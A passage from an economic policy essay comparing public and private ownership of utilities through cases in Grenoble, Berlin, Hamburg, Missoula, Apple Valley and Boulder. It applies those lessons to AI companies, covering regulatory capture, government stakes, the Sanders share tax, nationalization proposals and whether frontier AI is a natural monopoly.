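Hart, Shleifer and Vishny extended their model of public and private ownership to dishonest politicians. In their example, a politician who takes bribes decides whether to privatize a prison, and an honest official then negotiates the details. If the prison is private, its owner will later bargain with the official and keep half of the surplus. Companies therefore bid against each other to become the owner, until the winner offers the politician that entire half as a bribe.

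If the prison stays public, the politician can only sell the job of running it. In the model, that job is worth nothing in advance, because the official could replace the new manager before work began. The politician therefore gets no bribe under public ownership, but gets half of the surplus under private ownership, and so always privatizes.

The loss to everyone else can be much larger than the bribe. In the worked example in the section on quality, if each unit saved does 0.8 of harm and the public manager has λ = 0.5, public ownership produces a surplus of 1.8 and private ownership produces 0.6. If the basic service is worth exactly what it costs, a corrupt politician who chooses private ownership collects a bribe of 0.3 and reduces the surplus by 1.2.

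Patronage gives politicians a reason to keep services public even when a private company would run them better, because they can usually reward supporters more easily through a public body's payroll than through a contractor's. Whether a city should worry more about privatizing or about staying public therefore depends on whether its main problem is corrupt contracting or patronage. Grenoble's mayor had a concession to sell, so public operation removed an opportunity for corruption. A city whose water department hires party workers might do better with a private operator on a short contract.

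Lazy politicians resemble corrupt ones in this respect. They negotiate badly and don't enforce their contracts, and Hart and colleagues note that privatization locks a government into those mistakes. In Grenoble the mistakes would have lasted until 2014.

The bribery result depends on the politician having no further role in the service. In practice, a mayor who keeps a utility public may also influence what it buys, which can give suppliers a reason to offer bribes too.

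### Suppliers to public utilities

Milan had a public water service when a subsidiary of Vivendi (now Veolia) was involved in a $2 million bribery scheme over a $100 million contract to build a treatment plant. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Italian judges convicted a former city council president and a manager of the subsidiary in 2001, and both men appealed. The city excluded the subsidiary from the bidding and gave the contract to Suez, whose own subsidiary had been at the center of the Grenoble case.

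In a larger case in South Africa, a judicial commission reported in 2022 that managers at Eskom, the government-owned power company, had favored a coal supplier linked to the politically connected Gupta family and had paid it hundreds of millions of rand in advance. The family has denied wrongdoing. Public ownership did not protect Eskom, because political influence over its leadership was part of the problem.

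Most suppliers have less influence than this. Avrillier told the French inquiry that Grenoble's public services kept buying from private firms after the takeover, including subsidiaries of Lyonnaise des Eaux, because a city doesn't make its own pipes or meters. But the public operator now wrote the specification and could place its next order with another company. This works for pipes because many companies make them to common standards and the operator still has engineers who know what to ask for.

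### How AI companies influence regulators

Most governments have few people who can evaluate a frontier model. Grenoble was in a similar position in 1995, when it had no one left to check its water company. *Law Proofing the Future* describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, mostly the dominant companies.

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 and excluded anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 interviews. A company sets the agenda when it influences which problems officials discuss and which solutions they start from, for example by publishing its own safety policy before anyone has drafted a law. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academic research in 10. Only four experts considered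 donations and gifts an important channel of influence at the time.

Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence companies had. They were mostly afraid of weak rules or none, and only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors. In public arguments, by contrast, "regulatory capture" often means that large companies want strict rules to keep out smaller rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the phrase in 2026 to a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

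These are opinions from a time when almost no AI rules were in force. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) instead examined the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. They were looking for information capture, in which companies overwhelm an agency with technical material that it can't assess, and found little support for the idea that public comments alone cause it. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law.

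This is good news only about the public part of the process. Tran and colleagues measured what people sent to agencies, not what the agencies believed or did. A company that can get a private meeting may not need a well-referenced comment. Their result fits quite well with what Wei's experts described, since agenda-setting mostly happens before an agency asks for comments.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 mechanisms of capture and report finding 249 instances in 100 news articles, mostly from Reuters, around the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and three international summits. The most common categories were trying to shape public debate and evading existing law or interpreting it in contested ways. Birhane and colleagues call the situation an emergency.

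The count doesn't show how much capture there is, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure that. The narrative they found most often was that regulation stifles innovation. Companies have an interest in spreading that argument, but it is sometimes correct, and under Wei's definition it counts as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public. The list is more useful as a guide to where to look for capture.

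Other industries may also try to steer an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, healthcare businesses and media companies, who have political influence. They could press a regulator to restrict useful services in the name of safety. A public AI operator would face the same pressure, perhaps more, because the ministers in charge would also need those professions' votes.

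### A government that owns part of an AI company

Birhane and colleagues' examples of close ties include public officials who own equity in companies their governments regulate. A government can also hold the shares itself. In July 2026, OpenAI proposed giving the American government a 5 percent stake in the company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as at an early stage. The stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, according to a CNBC report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). A 5 percent stake is far smaller than the half share in AI companies that has also come up in the debate.

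*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) noted that the stake would conflict with the government's role as a regulator. If a new safety rule reduced OpenAI's value by 10 percent, the government would lose about $4.3 billion on paper.

A government can still regulate companies when it has a financial interest in their profits. The United States takes 21 percent of companies' taxable profits through corporate income tax, and still regulates them. A stake in one company differs from this tax mainly because the tax applies to every company. If a customer leaves OpenAI for an equally profitable competitor, tax revenue stays about the same, but the value of a stake in OpenAI falls. A government that holds shares in one developer therefore has a reason to favor it over the others in procurement, competition policy and safety. Stakes in all the leading developers,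 which President Trump has discussed, would reduce favoritism among them but give the government a reason to protect the whole group from newcomers.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suspects that companies could find a small public stake attractive for this reason. It could cost them less than strict regulation or a forced breakup and work as "political insurance". Techdirt instead sees the pressure coming from the president, with companies giving up shares so that he won't attack them. Under either interpretation, regulation becomes part of a private bargain. Berlin's arrangement had the same weakness, although the city's share was ten times as large.

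Kalash proposes that a separate public fund hold any stake, with little or no voting power, and that the company get no exemption from liability, competition or safety law. The fund would keep the shares away from the officials who write the rules, but it would not remove the financial interest. If it paid citizens a yearly dividend, as Alaska does from its oil fund, voters would have a reason to oppose a rule that reduced the dividend. The dividend would at least be visible, unlike the returns in Berlin's contracts.

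### A public data center with one supplier

A government that builds its own data center avoids depending on a private developer but still has to buy chips. Nvidia makes most of the chips used for frontier AI, and two of Europe's largest public AI supercomputers, JUPITER in Germany and Isambard-AI in Britain, run on them. Programmers usually write for these chips with Nvidia's own software, CUDA, so switching to another maker's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code.

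Suppose a competitor offers equally good chips for €100 million, but switching would cost the public operator €30 million. The current supplier can charge up to €130 million before the operator gains by leaving. Leaving becomes more expensive each year as more software is written for the same chips. If the operator rents from a cloud company instead of buying chips, it also has to move its data and retrain its staff when it switches.

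A high price of this kind comes from market power, and an operator can pay it knowingly. Capture starts when the supplier influences the operator's judgment. The supplier's engineers may help write the specification for the next purchase, because nobody on the public side knows the system as well. The specification then describes the supplier's next product, and the tender attracts only one serious bid. This can happen without bribery, and the officials may sincerely believe they chose the best machine.

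Grenoble's experience suggests keeping enough engineers on the public payroll to write the specification and check the bills. An operator can also buy in stages from at least two suppliers and require software that runs on both suppliers' chips. This costs more at first, and it may mean slower machines while one company's chips are clearly better. A government that wants a frontier model as soon as possible would probably accept dependence on a single supplier.

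### Which opportunities disappear and which only move

Under public operation, officials have no concession to award, so they cannot sell a 25-year monopoly for a bribe. Private shareholders also lose their claim to a guaranteed return. But the public operator still spends most of the money that the private one did, so people who want to profit from the service will turn to its purchasing and hiring. Each of these decisions is smaller than the award of a concession, so a corrupt one does less damage and the operator can correct it sooner, but auditors have many more of them to check.

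A single order of chips for a public AI operator could be worth far more than Grenoble's entire water contract, and the operator might have only one or two possible suppliers. Moving the opportunity for corruption from the concession to procurement would therefore help much less than it did for water.

Even a small public developer could help regulators recognize implausible claims from private companies, because its staff would know from their own work what a training run costs and how long a serious safety test takes. Grenoble lost this kind of knowledge about its water service within about six years of privatizing it. The benefit depends on the staff sharing what they know with the regulator, and on enough of them staying when private companies offer them jobs.

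Private developers would keep lobbying if a public option existed, including about the public option itself. Tennessee law prevents Chattanooga's public utility from selling broadband outside the area where it supplies electricity. Private providers have lobbied to keep that restriction, although some rural households just beyond the boundary had poor service. AI companies could seek a similar limit on a public model, such as a law reserving it for government offices and universities.

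## Compensation and timing in a public takeover

A government that wants to take over a private service can wait for the operator's contract to end, end the contract early, or buy the assets. If the owner refuses to sell, the government can often expropriate the assets (Americans call this eminent domain) and have a court set the price. Waiting costs least where the city already owns the network, because otherwise the city has to buy the pipes or wires even after the company's right to operate has run out.

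### Why Spanish councils wait

Most Spanish takeovers happened when a concession expired. The council usually owned the network already, and a company whose contract has ended has no claim to the profits it might have earned from the next one. At most, the council owes compensation for recent works whose cost the company has not yet recovered.

Ending a concession early is much harder. The council must justify the decision on grounds of efficiency, and it must pay the company for investments it has not recovered and for the profits it would have made in the remaining years. A company that earns €100,000 a year and has eight years left could claim up to €800,000 in lost profits, which is the margin the council hoped to save.

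A council owes less compensation if it can prove that the company seriously breached its contract. This is little help to a council complaining about quality the contract never specified.

EU law leaves the choice between public and private ownership to national governments, but it makes a council decide again when a concession expires. The council generally can't extend the old concession or give a new one to a company it likes, because EU principles of equal treatment and transparency call for open competition. It can skip the competition if it gives the work to its own company. For this exception to apply, the council has to control the company much as it controls its own departments, the company has to do more than 80 percent of its work for the council, and private investors normally can't hold shares in it. EU employment law usually moves the old operator's local staff to the new operator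 on their existing terms, so a town without water engineers can still take over a working service.

### The Berlin and Hamburg buybacks

A German city gains less than a Catalan one when a concession expires. A German electricity concession lasts at most 20 years, and the city must then choose the next holder in a fair competition, with its own company competing on equal terms. If that company wins, it still has to pay the old holder a reasonable price for the wires.

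In Berlin, the city's company beat Vattenfall, which belongs to the Swedish state, for the electricity concession in 2019. Vattenfall sued and won on appeal, but then offered to sell the grid anyway, explaining that more years of litigation would make it hard to decide on investments worth billions of euros. The sale, which returned the grid to local public ownership, closed on July 1, 2021, for €2.1 billion, according to *As advisor in the remunicipalisation of Stromnetz Berlin GmbH*, an announcement by Becker Büttner Held, the law firm that advised the city. A motion before the city's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin (2021), provided for loan guarantees of up to €1.85 billion, or 88 percent of the price.

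Berlin also bought Vattenfall's district heating business in 2024, for just under €1.4 billion (State of Berlin, 2024). Vattenfall noted that the business would need billions more in investment to meet its climate targets. Berlin had already spent about €1.2 billion in 2012 and 2013 buying out the private shareholders in its water utility.

Hamburg agreed on terms years in advance. In September 2013 its voters instructed the city to take back the electricity, gas and heating networks. By January 2014 the city had contracts with Vattenfall, according to the Hamburg Senate's *Umsetzung des Volksentscheids über die Hamburger Strom-, Fernwärme- und Gasleitungsnetze* (2014). The heating contract set a minimum price of €950 million, as Vattenfall confirmed when the city decided to buy.

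In May 2018 an accounting firm valued the business at €645 million, about €305 million below the minimum price for all the shares, according to an expert opinion on the purchase, *Stellungnahme Fernwärme HH* (2018). The valuation assumed that the business would follow Vattenfall's plans, including taking heat from a coal plant, so it might have been worth more under the city's own plans. Still, agreeing on a minimum price in advance shifted the risk of a fall in value from the seller to the city.

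### Missoula's purchase of its water company

In Missoula, Montana, a forced purchase took more than three years. In January 2014 the city offered $50 million for Mountain Water, which belonged to the investment firm Carlyle. Carlyle refused, and the city went to court that May. Mountain Water's employees joined the case against the city, which had to prove that public ownership was "more necessary" than private. A trial judge agreed with the city in 2015, and the Montana Supreme Court upheld the decision in *City of Missoula v. Mountain Water Company* (2016).

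A separate panel of court-appointed commissioners set the company's value. KGVO's *Mountain Water valuation set at $88.6 million*, a local radio report, gives the figures each side wanted. The table also includes the value on which the state regulator let the company earn a return.

| Value of Mountain Water | $ million |
|---|---|
| Original cost less depreciation, used to set customers' bills | 36.0 |
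| Amount the city wanted to pay | 46.0 |
| Market value set by the commissioners | 88.6 |
| Amount Carlyle hoped for | 146.0 |

The gap between the value used to set bills and the market value hurts customers. The regulator had allowed a return of 9.18 percent on $36 million, or about $3.3 million a year. The city had to borrow enough to pay the market value, plus its costs. In the Montana Public Service Commission's *PSC Statement on Mountain Water Transfer* (2017), the regulator's vice-chairman said that customers would pay private investors more than before, because the city was borrowing from such investors.

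The commission did not know what interest rate the city would pay. If the city borrowed $110 million, the low end of its plans, interest would exceed $3.3 million at any rate above 3 percent, so the prediction was plausible. But the comparison was not quite fair. The city's initial loan of $140.4 million also paid for system improvements and a cash reserve, according to Missoula Current's *At the stroke of midnight, it's Missoula Water*, and a private owner would have charged customers for improvements too.

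The city took over in June 2017. It paid $84 million for the company, $6.8 million to developers with a claim against it, and $7.5 million in transition costs, mostly lawyers' fees. The total was $98.3 million, almost double the city's first offer. The mayor said the city's attorneys had originally estimated the legal costs at $400,000 (MTPR, *City Of Missoula Takes Ownership Of Mountain Water Company*, 2017).

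### Apple Valley and the California Supreme Court

Carlyle also owned the water company in Apple Valley, a California desert town of more than 70,000 people. The town had declined to buy the system for $2.5 million in 1988. In 2015, after steep price increases, it offered $50.3 million. Carlyle was then selling its California and Montana water companies together to Liberty Utilities for $327 million. From that price, the San Bernardino County Sentinel's *Judge Rules Against Apple Valley In Its H2O Eminent Domain Takeover Attempt* (2021) roughly valued Apple Valley's system at $109 million to $119 million. The town sued in January 2016, and in 2017 its voters allowed it to borrow up to $150 million for the purchase, according to *Judge makes preliminary ruling against Apple Valley taking over water system* (2021).

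After a 67-day trial, the judge ruled against the town in 2021. He found that the system had gone 30 years without a water quality violation, and that nobody at the town could run it. The town planned to hire Liberty's staff. Its expert had listed one of them as the future town engineer, but that employee testified that he "would not work for the town". The town's own evidence suggested that prices were unlikely to fall.

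The appeal was about how much a judge must defer to a council. When a California council expropriates land for a road, a court must normally accept its formal finding that the project is necessary, unless the council grossly abused its discretion. In 1992 the legislature made an exception for private electric, gas and water utilities, whose owners can try to prove the council wrong. In 2025 an appeals court held that the trial judge should still have deferred to Apple Valley.

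On August 24, 2026, the California Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. *Town of Apple Valley v. Apple Valley Ranchos Water* (2026) holds that the trial judge must weigh the evidence independently. The utility wins if it shows that the takeover more likely than not fails one of the legal requirements. The court gave the example of a party with 60 percent of the proof on its side, which would win under independent review but lose under the deferential test because the other 40 percent would be enough to support the council's decision.

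The ruling makes takeovers riskier for every Californian city that has to buy its utility, but it neither authorizes nor prohibits Apple Valley's purchase (Town of Apple Valley, 2026). The appeals court still has to consider whether the trial judge relied too much on events after the council's 2015 decision. The case has already produced a $13.2 million bill for attorneys' fees, which the town cited to the court as an example of what cities risk.

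Missoula won its trial and Apple Valley lost, and the important difference seems to be that Missoula convinced its judge that it could run the system. The burden of proof does not explain the results, because Missoula had to prove its case, whereas in Apple Valley the burden was on the utility.

### Boulder's abandoned bid for its electric grid

Boulder, Colorado, let its contract with the power company Xcel expire in 2010, mainly because it wanted cleaner electricity. Xcel still owned the wires and continued to supply the city. Boulder tried to expropriate the wires in 2014, but a court required it to get the state regulator's approval first, which took until 2019. Boulder then raised its offer from $68.5 million to $82 million and then to $94 million within a year, according to Boulder Beat's *Muni 101*.

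By November 2020 Boulder had spent $28.75 million and still did not know what the grid would cost, according to Boulder Beat's *Boulder ends 10-year municipalization effort as voters OK historic deal with Xcel* (2020). Determining the price would have taken another $5 million to $20 million in litigation, according to Canary Media's *As costs rack up in Boulder's push to split with Xcel*. About 53 percent of voters approved a settlement that gave Xcel a new contract.

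Boulder did get a price cap for its money. Under the City of Boulder's *Settlement Agreement* (2020), the city would pay at most $200 million for the grid, adjusted for inflation from 2024, if it tried again to take it over. These terms were better for a buyer than Hamburg's, which set a minimum price. But the cap excludes legal costs, most substations, and any claim by Xcel for assets that Boulder's departure would leave without customers. Utility Dive reported that Boulder can leave the contract for any reason in 2026, 2031 or 2036.

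Xcel then missed its local emissions targets for 2022 and 2024, and in December 2025 it shut off power to thousands of customers for days to prevent wildfires. The next month, the council drafted an angry letter that still made clear Boulder was not trying to leave, according to Boulder Reporting Lab's *Simply not acceptable* (2026). A right to leave puts little pressure on a company if leaving would cost the city much more than staying.

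### What English water shareholders would be owed

Catalan and French councils seem to have won lower prices when a public takeover was a realistic alternative. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the threat of a takeover against English water companies. In autumn 2026 he promised to repeal a law that stops public bodies from owning more than 0.5 percent of any such company, according to Common Wealth's *Muddying the Water*. Whether the companies take the threat seriously depends partly on how much compensation their shareholders would be owed.

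Opponents of nationalization often put the cost at about £100 billion, a figure that ministers used in 2025. It is close to the industry's regulatory capital value, a running total of what investors have put into the networks and not yet recovered through bills. Mountain Water's $36 million was a similar measure. But the companies have borrowed heavily, so most of the £100 billion is not owed to shareholders. On paper, the shares of a company with a regulatory value of £10 billion and debts of £8 billion are worth £2 billion. A government that bought the shares would also take on the debts, along with the customers whose bills repay them.

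The shares could be worth much less than £2 billion if investors expect fines or doubt that the company can repay its debts. European human rights law requires compensation that is reasonably related to the property's value, though it allows governments to pay less than market value in some economic reforms. Shareholders in Northern Rock, a British bank nationalized in 2008, got nothing. The law required the valuer to assume that the bank had no government support, and the courts upheld that assumption.

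Will Hutton and Andy Haldane argued in *The Guardian* in September 2026 for keeping the companies private under stricter governance. In his reply for Common Wealth, a think tank that favors public ownership, Chris Hayes cites Railtrack, the private owner of Britain's railway tracks. The state took back the tracks after putting Railtrack into special administration, a form of insolvency for essential services, and Hayes says this cost the government little. That is a good precedent for a water company that can't pay its debts. Shareholders in a solvent company would have a stronger claim to compensation, and if the government paid them very little, investors might demand higher returns from other private utilities.

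### The price of a whole AI company

Anthropic has no concession that a government could wait to expire, so a government that wanted to own the company would have to buy or expropriate it. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that the company was worth about $1.75 trillion after it listed its shares. At an illustrative interest rate of 4 percent, borrowing that much would cost $70 billion a year in interest, on top of operating costs such as chips and salaries. Repaying the loan over ten years would raise the yearly cost to about $216 billion.

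Buyers of listed companies usually have to pay more than the market price. A premium of 20 percent would raise the interest to $84 billion a year.

The government would receive the company's profits in return for these sums, and the purchase could pay for itself if the profits turned out as large as the share price implies. But a government would probably want to own an AI company to do less profitable things, such as delaying a dangerous model or serving schools cheaply. It would have to pay shareholders for profits it did not intend to make. If it bought at the top of a boom, taxpayers would also bear the losses when the boom ended.

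A government could regulate a company first and buy it later. Strict licensing might reduce the company's expected profits and therefore its price. When American courts set compensation, they usually ignore any fall in value that the planned takeover itself causes, so shareholders would argue that the rules were only a way to buy their company cheaply. The government would have a better answer if the rules applied to every developer and had a clear safety purpose.

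### Senator Sanders's half share

Senator Bernie Sanders proposes to avoid the cost by acquiring shares through a tax instead of buying them. His bill, introduced in June 2026, would make large AI companies pay a one-time 50 percent tax on their stock, in shares that would go into a public fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, mentions no payment to the existing owners.

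A company with 100 million shares could pay by issuing another 100 million to the fund. Each existing shareholder would then own half as much of the company. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out that these shareholders include pension funds, so the bill would take money from some of the people it is meant to help.

Sanders argues that the public is already entitled to a share because AI models learned from the work of tens of millions of people. This is a reasonable argument for charging companies that trained models on that work, but a weaker one for charging the others the bill would cover. According to Axios, the tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, including providers of data centers, computing infrastructure and robots. Companies such as Amazon would have to separate their AI business from everything else, which would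 be difficult when the same data centers serve both.

The fund's seven commissioners would use its votes to block decisions that harm the public. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list that Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. The fund would give the government far more influence than the 5 percent stake OpenAI has offered, and a larger financial interest in the companies the government regulates.

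The fund would also pay out 5 percent of its estimated $7 trillion each year, or $350 billion, which is more than $1,000 for every American. Axios notes that the fund could not sell its shares and that the bill does not specify where the money would come from. If it came from dividends, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year, because they would have to pay the same amount on the other half of their shares. Sanders says the companies would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would not lose money it had spent, but the yearly payments would shrink.

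A June 2026 post on a law blog hosted by the libertarian magazine *Reason* called the plan dangerous and unconstitutional. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, but not when it collects a tax. Companies would argue that a law transferring half the votes in selected businesses is a taking, even if Congress calls it a tax. The courts have not ruled on a law quite like this.

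Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public shareholding because it could give people a say in how AI changes work and public debate. They criticize the Trump administration for taking stakes in companies with little or no public discussion. One of those stakes, 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, is worth five times what the government paid. We can learn little about the Sanders plan from this return, because the government got the Intel shares in exchange for grant money.

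According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats take control in January 2027, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

### Nationalizing labs that fail

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders would have the government wait for the companies' price to collapse. They argue that AI models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are only slightly worse. If investors conclude that the companies will never make enough money, they think the government should take them over. National laboratories would then develop the models, and public utilities would run the data centers.

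A public takeover of a bankrupt AI company would resemble the Railtrack case. In a bankruptcy, lenders have first claim on what is left, and shareholders often get nothing. A buyer can also leave behind some of the company's obligations, such as long contracts for computing capacity it doesn't need. Congress did something similar in 1976, when it moved the tracks and trains of bankrupt northeastern railroads into Conrail, a new government-backed company. The parties argued about the price for years afterwards.

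So far the condition has not been met. Schneier and Sanders wrote in August 2026, when technology shares were falling, but three months later investors valued Anthropic at $1.75 trillion. Even if the market fell, a government would face other bidders. Google or Microsoft might pay more for a failed lab's researchers and customers than Congress would.

The proposal's reason for taking over AI companies also conflicts with its plan for paying their staff. If free models are nearly as good as the ones these companies sell, a public body could run the free models instead. Schneier and Sanders answer that the companies have remarkably talented scientists and engineers, whose work is useful even if it never makes a profit. But they also want to cut the pay of the best-paid researchers to civil service levels, and say that anyone who dislikes this can leave. This would save money if the whole industry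 had collapsed and nobody else was hiring. If only one company had failed, its competitors could hire the researchers whose talent was the reason for taking it over.

### What a buyer would hold after a year

Buying a company's shares keeps its employment contracts in place, and about 1,800 people moved with Berlin's heating business. AI researchers could leave much more easily than those workers, partly because California does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

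In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and the board took him back within days. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but if those employees had left, it would have controlled a company with hardly any staff. A government that bought an AI developer against its researchers' wishes could be in the same position.

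Paying a fair price could make this worse. Many researchers own shares in their employer, and a buyout would turn those shares into cash. Someone who has just received $20 million doesn't need a government salary, and can afford to start a competing company. The government could pay part of the money only to those who stay for several years, which would raise the cost again. Senator Sanders's bill would create a different problem by making it more expensive to pay staff in shares. A company would have to give the fund half of any new shares it issued, so to give its staff shares worth $1 million, it would have to issue $2 million worth.

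Delay would also hurt a government buying an AI model much more than it hurts a city buying a utility. Apple Valley has been in court over its water system since January 2016, but the pipes will still carry water when the case ends. The transformer, the design behind today's leading AI models, was introduced in 2017, after that case began. Even a three-year case like Missoula's would be long enough for any model the government set out to buy to become obsolete. The owner would also have little reason to invest in the next model during the lawsuit, just as Vattenfall struggled to plan investments while it fought over Berlin's grid.

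Congress could shorten the wait by transferring the company first and letting the courts set the price later, as it did with the railroads. The government would then get current models and could keep them running for existing users. It would also get the training code, data and records of failed experiments, which are useful to researchers who can interpret them. Without those researchers, the longest-lasting assets would be the data centers and their power connections, if the company owned any.

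## Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly

Water is a natural monopoly, so households can't choose another supplier. This is an argument for public ownership however well a private company runs the system. If frontier AI is also a natural monopoly, a government might have to choose between owning the single supplier and regulating its prices. But if several developers can compete, buyers already have some protection, and a public operator would be entering a market instead of replacing a monopoly.

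### The natural monopoly test

An industry is a natural monopoly if one supplier can produce the whole output for less than two or more could by dividing it between them. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, write the condition for two suppliers as

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where Q = Q₁ + Q₂.

C(Q) is the cost of supplying the total quantity Q, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts the two suppliers would each provide. The condition must hold for every way of dividing Q between them.

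Suppose a town's water pipes cost $8 million a year however much water flows through them, and each cubic meter costs another 20 cents to treat and pump. The town uses 10 million cubic meters a year. Suppose also that an AI model costs $1 billion to train and lasts a year, that each task costs 1 cent in chips and electricity, and that customers want 500 billion tasks a year. These numbers are illustrative. The table shows the cost when each supplier has to pay for its own pipes or training.

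| Number of suppliers | Water: total cost | Per cubic meter | AI: total cost | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $1.00 | $6 billion | 1.2 cents |
| 2 | $18 million | $1.80 | $7 billion | 1.4 cents |
| 4 | $34 million | $3.40 | $9 billion | 1.8 cents |

A single supplier is cheapest for both water and AI, so the formula holds for both. But a second water network raises the total cost by 80 percent, while a second AI model raises it by only 17 percent, because most of the cost of AI is in running the model. If competition led both developers to cut their running costs by 20 percent, the saving would pay for the second training run, whereas no plausible improvement in pumping would pay for a second set of pipes.

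The formula also compares the cost of making the same product in the same way, so it leaves out any improvement a competitor might bring. And it assumes that the single supplier has room to grow. Goldstein and Salib point out that a factory with high fixed costs can be the cheapest source of a product only until it reaches capacity. An AI developer whose chips are all in use has to buy more, as a new competitor would.

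Several developers can survive only if their products differ. If two of them sold identical models, they could undercut each other until the price fell to 1 cent and neither could recover its training costs. In practice, one model may be better at coding and another at mathematics, and many customers pay for both. At a price of 1.8 cents, four developers splitting the market equally would each earn just enough to pay for training.

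### How large the fixed costs are

Goldstein and Salib argue that training is cheap compared with the market it gives access to. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost about $100 million to train, and they cite speculation that GPT-5 cost closer to $1 billion. They estimate that running ChatGPT for its users costs perhaps $5 billion a year, against expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025.

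These figures understate the cost of staying at the frontier, because a developer also pays for researchers, experiments and failed training runs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of this spending goes to answering customers' requests, which is not a fixed cost, but a newcomer would still need billions of dollars before it could compete.

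A growing market may not make room for more developers either. The economist John Sutton explained in the early 1990s why some industries stay concentrated as they grow. If companies compete by spending on quality, they spend more as the market grows, but their number doesn't increase. In the example above, suppose demand doubles to a trillion tasks and each developer doubles its training budget to $2 billion. At a price of 1.8 cents, the market still has room for only four developers. Sutton's explanation fits frontier AI fairly well. It predicts a handful of developers that compete hard, unlike a town with one water company.

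A monopoly could also come from the demand side. Facebook became more useful as more people joined it, and an AI developer with more users collects more data, which it could use to build a better model. Goldstein and Salib think user data matters much less than it did. Developers now make most of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. This depends more on well-designed problems than on users' conversations. User data could become important again as developers train models for jobs where answers can't be checked automatically.

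### Competition among frontier developers

A monopoly looked more likely in 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, though they expected intense competition among models behind the frontier.

By late 2026 three companies were close together at the top, and the lead passed from one company to another twice in three weeks. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into a single index. On October 27, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while Google's best model had 50. In the first week of November, Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 60 (Souissi, *Google prend la tête, un seul classement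 ne suffit plus*, 2026). By November 17 Anthropic led again with Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

How models rank also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but finds it weak at software engineering.

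Three leading companies is still a small number. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal companies score 2,000. The AI market's score fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so the AI market was still highly concentrated, though much less than before.

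Other developers follow some months behind, and many of them publish their weights. Goldstein and Salib say that these open models regularly match what the best model could do six months earlier. They say this happens because the cost of training a model to a given level halves about every eight months, and because the last bit of performance costs far more than everything before it. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which was much better than GPT-4, for just over $5 million. That figure leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research, but Goldstein and Salib reply that anyone copying the result doesn't have to repeat that research.

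The gap may be wider than these comparisons suggest. When Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index in October 2026, the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. The new version relies more on private questions, which developers can't train their models on, so the old one may have understated the gap. The argument that nobody can hold a lead for long also depends on how AI research works now. Followers could fall further behind if leading companies publish less, or keep their best models to themselves and use them to develop the next ones.

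Customers switch quickly when a better model appears. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between companies' models by changing one line of text. A typical frontier model lost half its revenue share within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96 percent within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share.

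The marketplace grew about twelvefold over the same year, so a typical frontier model still on sale earned only 8 percent less than before. OpenRouter also attracts the customers most willing to switch. Large businesses that have built and tested their systems around one model probably switch more slowly. Even on OpenRouter, a model's share of programming work halved in nine weeks, while its share of translation work did not decline.

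### How quickly AI gets cheaper

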